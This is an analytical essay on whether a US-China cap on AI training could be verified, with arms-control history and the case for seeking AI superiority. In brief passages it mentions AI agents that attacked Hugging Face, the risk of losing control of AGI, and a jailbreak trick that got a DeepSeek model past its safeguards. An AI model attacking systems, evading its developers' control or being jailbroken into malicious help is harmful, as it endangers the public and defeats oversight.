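Verifying the cap on training would require both remote surveillance and on-site inspection. Satellites can look for large data centres, much as spies counted battleships, but inspectors would have to go inside to check what the computers are doing. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes what else inspectors might learn there: how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. Better AI would help inspectors detect a forbidden training run, but it would also help their government extract secrets from records that looked harmless at the time of the inspection.

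Fear of spying could create a vicious circle. A government that fears spying gives inspectors less data. The other side becomes less certain about compliance, and opponents of the agreement there demand more access, which increases the first government's fear. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The right number depended on how much doubt each government would tolerate, so no technical measurement could settle it. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection.

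Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that leadership changes or social unrest can open the way to arms control, and that rivals who had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on intensive verification, though such opportunities are hard to plan for.

### The "dead zone"

Vaynman and Volpe, whose proposal for an AI cartel starts from the same difficulty, explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) why AI is an especially bad case. They classify technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely a country's economy and armed forces depend on them. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is also widely used, a closer look reveals more secrets. They call this combination the "dead zone."

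A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian purpose, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, as Daley points out. The factory around it may also be full of trade secrets. AI is even more widespread, so Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, reject the idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants.

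This is a strong case against trying to verify that a company's models have no military use. It applies less directly to a cap on training, which covers civilian and military models alike, so inspectors wouldn't have to work out what a model was for. They would still have to distinguish training from serving customers, which can use the same chips, and enter buildings where commercial and perhaps military work goes on side by side.

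Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general will probably fail, but they think superintelligence is different. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, so it would stand out from most civilian AI. The economy would not depend on superintelligence before it existed. Governments could protect many of their secrets by keeping military AI out of the buildings used for large training runs. Rivals can already see those buildings by satellite, so basic monitoring would reveal little new to them.

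Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest for the next training run at Memphis. The site draws nearly a gigawatt, and no other kind of AI work needs to look quite like a training run on all its chips. But the site also serves several companies, so separating the work would cost money. The argument depends even more on superintelligence still requiring enormous computing power in one place, as they concede in a footnote.

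Training a model of a given ability takes less computation each year. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that can be reliably detected by satellite, would take three years to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations today. If the threefold yearly gain in efficiency cited in the MIRI draft continues, the same cluster could produce an equally able model in about four months after two years of progress, and in two weeks after four. Lowering the cap would make these shorter runs illegal, but inspectors would still have to find them. Limits on research could slow the efficiency gains, but would be even harder to verify.

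A government could also split a training run across many sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would draw about five megawatts per site, too little for satellites to detect reliably. Together they could reach 10²⁷ operations in about four months if the chips lost no time exchanging data. But in practice exchanging data would take some time, and twenty sites would need more staff who might reveal the project. Scher and Thiergart still expect that inspectors will have to monitor fairly small data centres as distributed training methods improve.

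Stockpiled chips would make both strategies easier. A million unaccounted-for H100s in one place would need about a gigawatt of power, which would be almost impossible to conceal, but a government could divide them among a hundred or more small sites. Tracking new chips would at least prevent the stockpile from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors control all new supply, they have to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

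Katzke and Futerman are probably right that a superintelligence project would be conspicuous now, if it needs a frontier-sized data centre. They are less likely to be right about a project several years into a pause. They also consider imperfect verification good enough, but a government that feared losing the race more than the race itself would demand much better evidence, and the dead zone would be a bigger obstacle for that government.

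### What could governments verify now?

With full access to each other's sites, the two governments could roughly check a high cap within one or two years. They could count chips, guard the gates, restrict connections between groups of chips, and use satellites and human sources to look for large hidden clusters. They could also check the milder rule Daley considers, which requires each side to announce large training runs in advance. A company could still cheat for a while, and evidence that arrived after it had trained and copied the model would come too late to prevent anything.

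More precise checks that also protect secrets still have to be developed. Scher and Thiergart's estimates imply that it would take about two or three years to design secure boxes, mass-produce them and fit them to existing chips. Secure features inside new AI chips would take three to five years, plus the time to replace the old chips. Methods for re-running work in a trusted building may come sooner, but the governments would have to agree on the building. There is no date by which reliable verification is likely for a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations or a complete ban on research.

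These estimates date from November 2024 and count from the start of serious work. In 2026, much of that work was still at the proposal stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no prototype of a system that would require several parties to approve a training run before it could begin. Scientists spent two decades testing ideas for the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, some of that time before governments were ready to negotiate the treaty. Daley wants American and Chinese experts to begin similar tests on AI in much shorter cycles, if necessary without official backing. The experts could find out what each device detects and what secrets it leaks before either government has to decide on a limit.

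## What does the history of arms control suggest?

In earlier arms control, governments had to judge both whether a rival was keeping an agreement and what it would do with an advantage it gained later. Inspectors can answer only the first question. AI makes the second unusually hard because the advantage could be so large.

### The commitment problem

A state cannot credibly promise not to exploit a future advantage, so a rival may refuse a deal that both prefer today. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows how it can start a war between two states that understand each other perfectly.

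Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1 unit a year. Each values next year's benefit at 90% of this year's, so holding all of it forever is worth 10 units. Each side loses 1 unit if they go to war, and the winner takes everything. A has a 50% chance of winning a war this year, but will have an 80% chance from next year on.

A war now is worth 4 to each side (half of 10, minus 1). Splitting the benefit equally forever is worth 5 to each, so both prefer the split. But next year A will be strong enough to demand 90%, because B could get no more than the remaining 10% by fighting. Even if A gives B everything in the first year, peace is worth only 1.9 to B. So B attacks. In Fearon's model, this happens whenever:

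δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, c is B's cost of war, and δ is the value of next year's benefit relative to this year's. In the example, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01.

B attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. A government could fear a rival's superintelligence for the same reason, even if it were sure that the rival would never attack. Fearon also points out that repeated dealings don't help when the loser may be eliminated, since it could not punish the winner afterwards.

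One solution is for the rising state to limit how strong it becomes. If A held its later chance of winning to 56% and gave B everything in the first year, B would do slightly better by keeping the peace. This is the theoretical case for limiting AI development instead of relying on promises about how a government will use AI.

Concessions can shift power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands from Finland to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the advantage to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies disputes like this one, preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks. *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state has built it.

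The commitment problem rarely causes a war by itself. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, and Russia could not have credibly promised to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks that this made Germany more willing to risk war but that other causes were also necessary.

### The Baruch Plan: who goes first?

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear plants. The authority would spread the plants among several countries so that none would be far ahead if the system collapsed. Spreading them out was a sensible answer to the commitment problem, but the plan also relied on a speculative way of making nuclear fuel useless for bombs.

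Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal in June, did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the committee. He added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and proposed ending the Security Council veto on atomic matters, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). The committee had said nothing about enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

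Baruch's plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that Moscow had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress, and that Washington was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to go on with the plan.

The Soviet counter-proposal reversed the order. The United States would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each country would punish its own violators. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

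A fairer sequence of steps probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, as saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Many American officials saw little urgency because they thought the Soviet Union was many years behind, but it tested its first bomb in August 1949.

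Even so, AI negotiators would also face the problem of who makes concessions first. If China had to declare all its chips and data centres first, while the United States kept its export controls and its lead, Beijing could object just as Moscow did. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a symmetrical bargain would have been easier to find if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong. The United States and China are closer in AI models than the superpowers were in atomic weapons in 1946, but far apart in compute.

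### Battleships could be counted

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and similar large warships, which are much easier to see than AI development. The United States and Britain could each keep about 525,000 tons of these ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

The treaty had no inspectors, but Coe and Vaynman explain that battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty expected to miss small violations of the tonnage limits but not large ones. Being able to detect large violations eased the commitment problem while the limits lasted, because no country could gain a big lead in battleships before the others had time to respond.

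The limits held for over a decade, although the powers kept arming in other ways. In 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave, which freed it from the limits at the end of 1936. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which opposes a formal AI agreement, argues that the other members had by then planned their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted. That was a real disadvantage, but Japan left openly, and its rivals had two years to prepare. Counting ships could expose cheating, but it could not keep a government in the treaty once its aims had changed.

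The same governments also discussed limits on military aircraft but failed to agree. A factory that made commercial aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and Britain would not accept the inspections this made necessary. AI data centres are more like those factories than like battleships, which is why some scholars place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control.

### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

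The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and only in 1992 did Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admit the truth. R Street notes that South Africa and Iraq also ran secret programmes.

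The Biological Weapons Convention did nothing to ease the commitment problem. It had no inspections, so members had to trust each other's promises about work that could be done in ordinary-looking laboratories. A ban on AI research without inspections would have the same weakness, and cheating could be more dangerous. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet biological attack, but a country whose rival secretly built a superintelligence might have no deterrent.

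Opponents of AI arms control often cite Soviet cheating. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), for example, points to Soviet cheating on nuclear treaties. Soviet violations of the biological weapons ban are strong evidence against an unverified ban, but much weaker evidence against a cap on training that inspectors can check.

### Limiting a defence

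Also in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. With strong enough defences, one country could strike first and then shoot down the few missiles its rival had left, so it would no longer have to fear retaliation. Faced with that threat, the rival would have to build many more missiles or consider striking first itself.

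The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. The two governments cut this to one site each in 1974. They checked compliance with their own satellites and promised not to interfere with each other's. Coe and Vaynman argue that the talks succeeded, after a similar effort had failed in 1964, because satellites had improved.

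Of these agreements, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty dealt with the commitment problem most directly. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted a system that might have let one of them attack safely, before either had an effective national defence. Each remained vulnerable to retaliation, so neither had to rely on the other's goodwill. A cap that kept both sides from building superintelligence would follow the same reasoning. But a national missile defence needed large radars and years of construction, which gave the other side plenty of warning.

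*The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that supporters of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty managed to serve disarmament, stability and national advantage at once, so people could support it for different reasons. An AI agreement might similarly attract officials who fear losing control of AI, others who fear war, and some who want to hold back the rival. Broad support would make an agreement easier to sign, but not necessarily easier to keep. The United States, which wanted wider missile defences, left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

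### Does a crisis have to come first?

In October 1962 the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. During the crisis, messages between their leaders sometimes took hours to arrive. In June 1963 they signed the Hotline Agreement, which set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

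This sequence is the best evidence for the common claim that rivals agree only after a fright. The naval treaty and the Baruch Plan also followed terrible wars. Zaidi and Dafoe find that a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics can each lead governments to consider proposals that would normally seem naive.

However, a crisis does not always lead to an agreement. The Baruch Plan failed less than two years after Hiroshima. Rivals can also reach agreements without a crisis, as the superpowers did when they signed the ABM Treaty a decade after the Cuban crisis, while relations were improving. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, examines experience beyond that of America and Russia and concludes that arms control is possible in both tense and calmer times.

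Even the test ban owed a lot to earlier work. Negotiations had started in 1958, so both sides knew what they disagreed about by the time of the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis may have created the political will for a treaty, but diplomats and scientists had already worked out most of its content.

Vaynman emphasises political change at home instead, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles fits that explanation fairly well. The first talks failed in 1983, and new ones began in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev took power. But the negotiators also changed the inspections. The first American proposal would have let inspectors go almost anywhere, which the Americans later decided was too risky. The new version covered one missile factory on each side and used a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Coe and Vaynman give the new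 inspections much of the credit, but one case isn't enough to separate their effect from Gorbachev's.

The agreements of 1963 were also modest. Neither limited the number of missiles, and the Soviet Union later greatly expanded its missile force. The agreements barely raised the commitment problem because neither country had to accept a much weaker position, which may be why governments could agree on them so quickly.

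AI accidents could have a similar effect. The intrusion into Hugging Face gives governments a reason to want a hotline, but it does not force them to decide who would lead under a cap. A much worse accident might make them willing to discuss a cap, although they could also blame each other and race harder. Waiting for such an accident would be dangerous, because people might not be able to recover from it.

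### How different is AI?

| | Earlier cases | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Countable objects | Battleships and missile-defence sites, but not germs | Chips and large data centres, but not ideas or copies of models |
| Military value already proven | Yes for atomic bombs and battleships; doubtful for missile defence | Yes for some uses; not for superintelligence |
| Private ownership | Governments owned or ordered the weapons | Companies own most leading models |
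| Speed of change | Usually years | Often months |
| Shared frightening experience | Two world wars, Hiroshima and the Cuban crisis | Much smaller accidents |

Negotiators could benefit when a weapon's value is still unproven, since states sometimes find it easier to give up weapons they don't yet have. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists the bans on weapons of mass destruction in space and on weapons in Antarctica as arms control successes, though few governments thought a base in Antarctica would decide the balance of power.

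Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, additional ones are worth much less to it. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. The superpowers could accept a limit on missiles because each already had enough, but the United States and China may never feel they have enough AI.

Private ownership is a new difficulty, though perhaps a smaller one. Private shipyards built many battleships, but governments were their only customers for these ships and could cancel the orders. AI companies have millions of other customers. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that the leading AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than governments can write rules. Still, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants, so a treaty can apply to companies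 if governments pass the necessary laws.

The speed of AI development is harder to deal with. Diplomats needed almost five years to negotiate the test ban. In that time, the largest AI data centre would double in size about eight times if it kept growing at its recent pace. A limit that seemed strict when talks began could be obsolete before anyone signed it, or so far below existing capacity that nobody would accept it.

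Some differences are encouraging. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than they had in 1946, and that their interests were less directly opposed.

### A small and selective record

These cases can't establish reliable rules. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), more than a dozen nuclear agreements have included verification, but the only other major arms agreements to do so since the Second World War are one on chemical weapons and one, now abandoned, on conventional forces in Europe. Many of the nuclear agreements also involved the same two countries, so they are not independent tests.

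Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is in some ways a single observation, since one large shock might have changed the result. They recommend studying how officials reasoned as well as whether the plan succeeded. Coe and Vaynman partly address the shortage of cases by examining three settings that account for almost 40% of all arming worldwide over the past two centuries. This makes their cases important, but not necessarily similar to AI.

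A list of treaties also leaves out cases where states showed restraint without a treaty. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and then Gorbachev announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. Vaynman's research suggests that when political change makes the future uncertain, states that had relied on an informal understanding may turn it into a treaty with only light monitoring.

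If governments often hold back without signing anything, the history of treaties makes restraint look rarer than it is. But informal restraint can end without warning. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated. In 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a large series of tests it had prepared in secret. An informal pause in AI training would carry a similar risk if both countries kept adding chips, because either could immediately resume at full speed.

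## Why might a government prefer to get there first?

An agreement protects a country only while its rival complies, as the Soviet return to nuclear testing in 1961 showed. A country with a big enough lead in AI would be safe even if its rival broke its promises or made none. This is the basic case for seeking lasting superiority, and American policy is much closer to that approach than to any of the proposed treaties.

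### From Bostrom to an "eternal 1991"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea of a decisive strategic advantage years before ChatGPT. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he was asking how open or closed AI research might produce one, and was not writing about competition between great powers. American officials and AI companies later applied the idea to China, coming to believe that whichever country reached AGI first could use it to dominate the other.

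In 2024 Amodei turned this belief into a foreign policy he called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment to make them. It would use military superiority as a threat and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated until their best option was to give up the contest. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the dominance the United States gained when the Soviet Union collapsed that year. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, quotes these passages at length in *The Hopium Wars* to attack them.

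Amodei later described the advantage of getting there first in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), where he imagined a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. Ten million could work on each of military strategy, weapons research and making drones. A country three years behind might then resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND describe two ways AGI could change the balance between countries. It might suddenly produce "wonder weapons" that give the first country to build them a significant advantage, or it might shift global power more broadly. Fearon examines both possibilities in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, and also lists the three other problems Mitre and Predd identify: amateurs could build weapons of mass destruction, AI could itself be a threat, and relations between states could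 become less stable. A leading country would be as exposed to those three as any other.

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, is the official, less dramatic version of this outlook. One of its aims is to export American chips, models and software so that other countries build on them. A country could dominate the world market this way without being able to disarm a nuclear power, so an official can support the plan without believing in a decisive strategic advantage.

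### What a leader gains that no treaty offers

A government with superior AI would depend less on verification. Under a treaty, the United States would have to trust that inspectors had found any hidden chips and that nobody was doing forbidden research on a single server. A leading country would also worry about secret projects, but it would have better AI to detect them and defend itself. If a treaty collapsed after both sides had become equal, the former leader would no longer have its lead to protect it.

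A lead also brings bargaining power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company's main policy paper on China, argues that the United States and its allies could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Washington could then press Beijing on AI governance and trade, and Anthropic expects safety talks to go best when the American lead is large. There is only limited historical support for this. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons, and Stalin still did not accept its terms.

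The country in the lead would also write most of the rules. Anthropic's main fear is that powerful AI might help dictators keep power. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people could refuse or be too few. AI might remove that limit. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be almost as bad as extinction may accept a considerable risk of accidents to prevent it.

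Even without superintelligence, a lead of a few months in AI can matter a great deal. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws on its own. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws.

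Supporters of superiority also argue that a comfortable lead leaves time for safety testing that a close race does not. It may also matter who has the lead. Anthropic cites American government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards. The American models used for comparison complied with 8%.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from many of the restrictions it recommends. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but a Chinese official could make most of the same argument, and the two governments can't both get there first. Neither has more reason than the other to rely on its rival's word, and Beijing would not want American companies to write the rules for Chinese society.

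### Denying the rival chips

Export controls are the main way to pursue superiority. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and related equipment in October 2022 to hinder the modernisation of China's armed forces, then added less powerful chips and more countries a year later. By January 2025, Amodei was defending the controls with a broader aim, to keep democracies at the forefront of AI development.

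That month the outgoing Biden administration went much further. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, but exempted eighteen allies and partners and capped exports to many of the others. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) notes that the rule also covered the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of the most advanced private models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

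Meanwhile, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips had found they could rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, partly to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. It limits how much compute data centres can rent to Chinese companies without a licence, and it requires a licence for most advanced chips sent to those four countries and Brazil. It can apply to chips already installed if the data centre later rents them to Chinese companies above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also covers data centres that train models on a Chinese company's behalf, and existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, according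 to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Officials will review applications case by case, so the rule isn't an outright ban. Its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had told companies that renting out computing power was not subject to its export rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The department said it issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign of disagreement within the government.

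The United States has not consistently pursued superiority over China in AI. President Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200, a fairly advanced chip, although Beijing has avoided buying it because it wants to develop its own industry. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* attributes American caution partly to China's ability to restrict exports of the rare earths used in missiles and drones. American data centres also rely on many Chinese components. A government that thought the next few years would decide who ruled the world would probably accept a shortage of rare earths, so Washington seems to treat AI as one important interest among several.

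### Would the leader arrive first, and soon enough?

The argument for superiority rests on six assumptions. The country must get there first, and its advantage must come quickly. The advantage must be large enough to coerce a nuclear power, and it must last. The rival must neither attack nor steal the technology, and the leader must keep control of its own system. Even if each assumption were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all six held would be only about one in four. More modest aims, such as better cyber defence or a larger share of the market, depend on fewer of these assumptions.

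The United States is the most likely to reach AGI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the average gap between the countries' best public models at about seven months. It suggests adding two more, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. For Beijing, the assumption that it would get there first is the weakest of the six, because China would start the race from behind, with far fewer chips.

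But seven or nine months is much less than the three years in Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen. Even the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be shorter. If AI research sped up threefold, though, a 12-month lead would contain as much progress as three years do now, and Amodei believes a large acceleration began in the summer of 2026.

The country would still have to turn a better model into military power before its rival caught up. Anthropic thinks a government could deploy new abilities in targeting, hacking or drone coordination within weeks. Fearon expects it to take much longer. An AI might design a drone swarm in an afternoon, but people would still have to build factories, settle disputes between organisations and train soldiers. Anthropic and Fearon probably disagree partly because they have different weapons in mind. Software can spread through an army in weeks,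 as Anthropic says, and the Firefox example suggests that a short lead would matter most in cyberattack, but a few months is probably too short to build a new kind of air force.

### Would AGI overcome nuclear weapons?

Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues most directly challenges the idea of a decisive advantage. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. The United States has thousands more warheads but hasn't persuaded North Korea to give up its own.

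Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Better drones or a larger economy would therefore give a country that leads in AI little power to coerce China or the United States over anything vital.

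To escape this, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the operation. If it needed 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, everything would work only about 37% of the time. Fearon also argues that no leader could know the real figure, because even an AGI would have to estimate it from simulations full of untested assumptions. He cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer, and that the defender can make the task harder by adding decoys.

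A cyberattack on the enemy's command system looks easier, but the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up by firing missiles or overthrowing the government. The defender could also isolate its systems more strictly from outside networks and use printed codes. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, where an enemy's submarine hunters can't go.

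Missile defence is even less likely to work. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partway around the Earth in orbit can change course at random, and no intelligence can predict a random choice. Decoys would multiply the targets. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that arrived by truck or underwater drone. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries, and Ukraine has already smuggled attack drones deep into Russia. Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean, seemingly in part because it worried about American missile defences.

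Fearon doesn't rule out a benefit from being first. An early lead in targeting might, for example, help China disable American forces near Taiwan or help the United States protect them. That lead could decide who holds territory that neither side would risk its cities for.

Fearon's argument assumes that the defender has well-designed forces and enough time to improve them. After a sudden jump in AI ability, the old precautions might stop working before new ones were ready. Fearon also admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of enemy leaders or officers. But he warns against assuming that a superintelligence could do anything physics allows. If it could do almost anything, it would make little sense to trust even one's own government with it. A superintelligence powerful enough to prove Fearon wrong would therefore be the hardest kind for its own country to control.

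### How long would a lead last?

Chinese companies stay close partly by following. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Distillation is one form. A follower can also copy methods that have already worked, hear about research ideas at parties, steal secrets, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for a fraction of the price. ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting, China would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of about seven.

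American companies now hide their models' full reasoning from customers to make copying harder. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that this and other safeguards cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but the company expects attackers to find ways around them. Some information is also hard to hide. When a model writes software for a customer, it runs tools and edits files on the customer's computer, so a competitor posing as a customer can record every action and train its own model on them.

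More chips would extend the lead only modestly. The Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute alone should provide a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. At that rate, a 24-month lead would require about 170 times China's compute, even if all copying stopped. This extrapolation leaves out that AI may speed up AI research most where there are the most chips. Anthropic expects that to happen, and it is the best reason to think a lead could grow by itself.

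Anthropic rejects the word "race" because there may be no finish line at which one side wins for good. This is more cautious than the idea of an "eternal 1991", in which one side has a lasting lead. A lead that a country has to renew every year may be valuable, but it can't permanently replace a treaty.

Drafting also weakens the case for going at full speed, because if Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, an American slowdown would slow China too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or research methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer safety tests before release might not shrink it at all, since Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to copy. If that is right, the United States could slow down somewhat without an agreement and still stay ahead, an option China lacks because it is behind.

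### What would the rival do?

Beijing would see this happening, and the strategy's supporters have said in print that the entente aims to leave it no better choice than to give up. Katzke and Futerman argue that the larger and more permanent the expected advantage, the stronger the motive for a preventive attack.

A rival might attack the supply of chips rather than a data centre. The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips, when it would otherwise have held back. This is speculation, but Taiwan matters to both countries and lies close to China.

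The same article disputes the military reasons for the controls, describing China's leading AI developers as civilian companies with few or no links to the armed forces. But Anthropic reports that the Chinese military has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Both accounts could be largely true, since an army can buy a model from a company that never set out to serve it. If so, chip controls can't slow China's military AI without also slowing its medical research and software industry, and Beijing has good reason to see them as an attempt to hold back the whole country.

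*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry condemned Amodei's September 2026 essay, which called for tighter chip controls, within days of its publication.

### Who would control the winner's AI?

Tegmark argues that the entente would lose even if it built AGI first. He calls the contest a "suicide race" because both sides lose as soon as either finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. *The Hopium Wars* argues that AGI is this kind of race because researchers are closer to building it than to controlling it. Companies mostly train their models not to say harmful things, which doesn't ensure that the models have no harmful goals. The first AGI will also probably combine language models with memory, databases and other programs, and research on controlling such combinations had barely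 begun when he wrote. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan.

Events since Tegmark wrote in 2024 have supported him more than his opponents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were a combination of this kind, and they belonged to an American leader rather than a careless follower. Amodei himself now accepts that safety work needs more time. According to The Cairo Review, he warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm" for safety catastrophes.

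Amodei would use the lead to buy that time. He urges democracies to keep their lead as large as possible while their companies slow down. This is the best reply to Tegmark, but it works only if the leader slows down when it is ahead. Competition among American companies and a president who rejects slowing down make that doubtful.

A reader of Tegmark's essay suggested, and it seems right, that the two sides mainly disagree about which disaster is more likely, losing control of AI or a permanent dictatorship that uses it. Who builds AGI first matters little if loss of control is much more likely, but enormously if dictatorship is. No experiment can settle the question in advance, and people on both sides tend to state their estimates with more confidence than the evidence allows.

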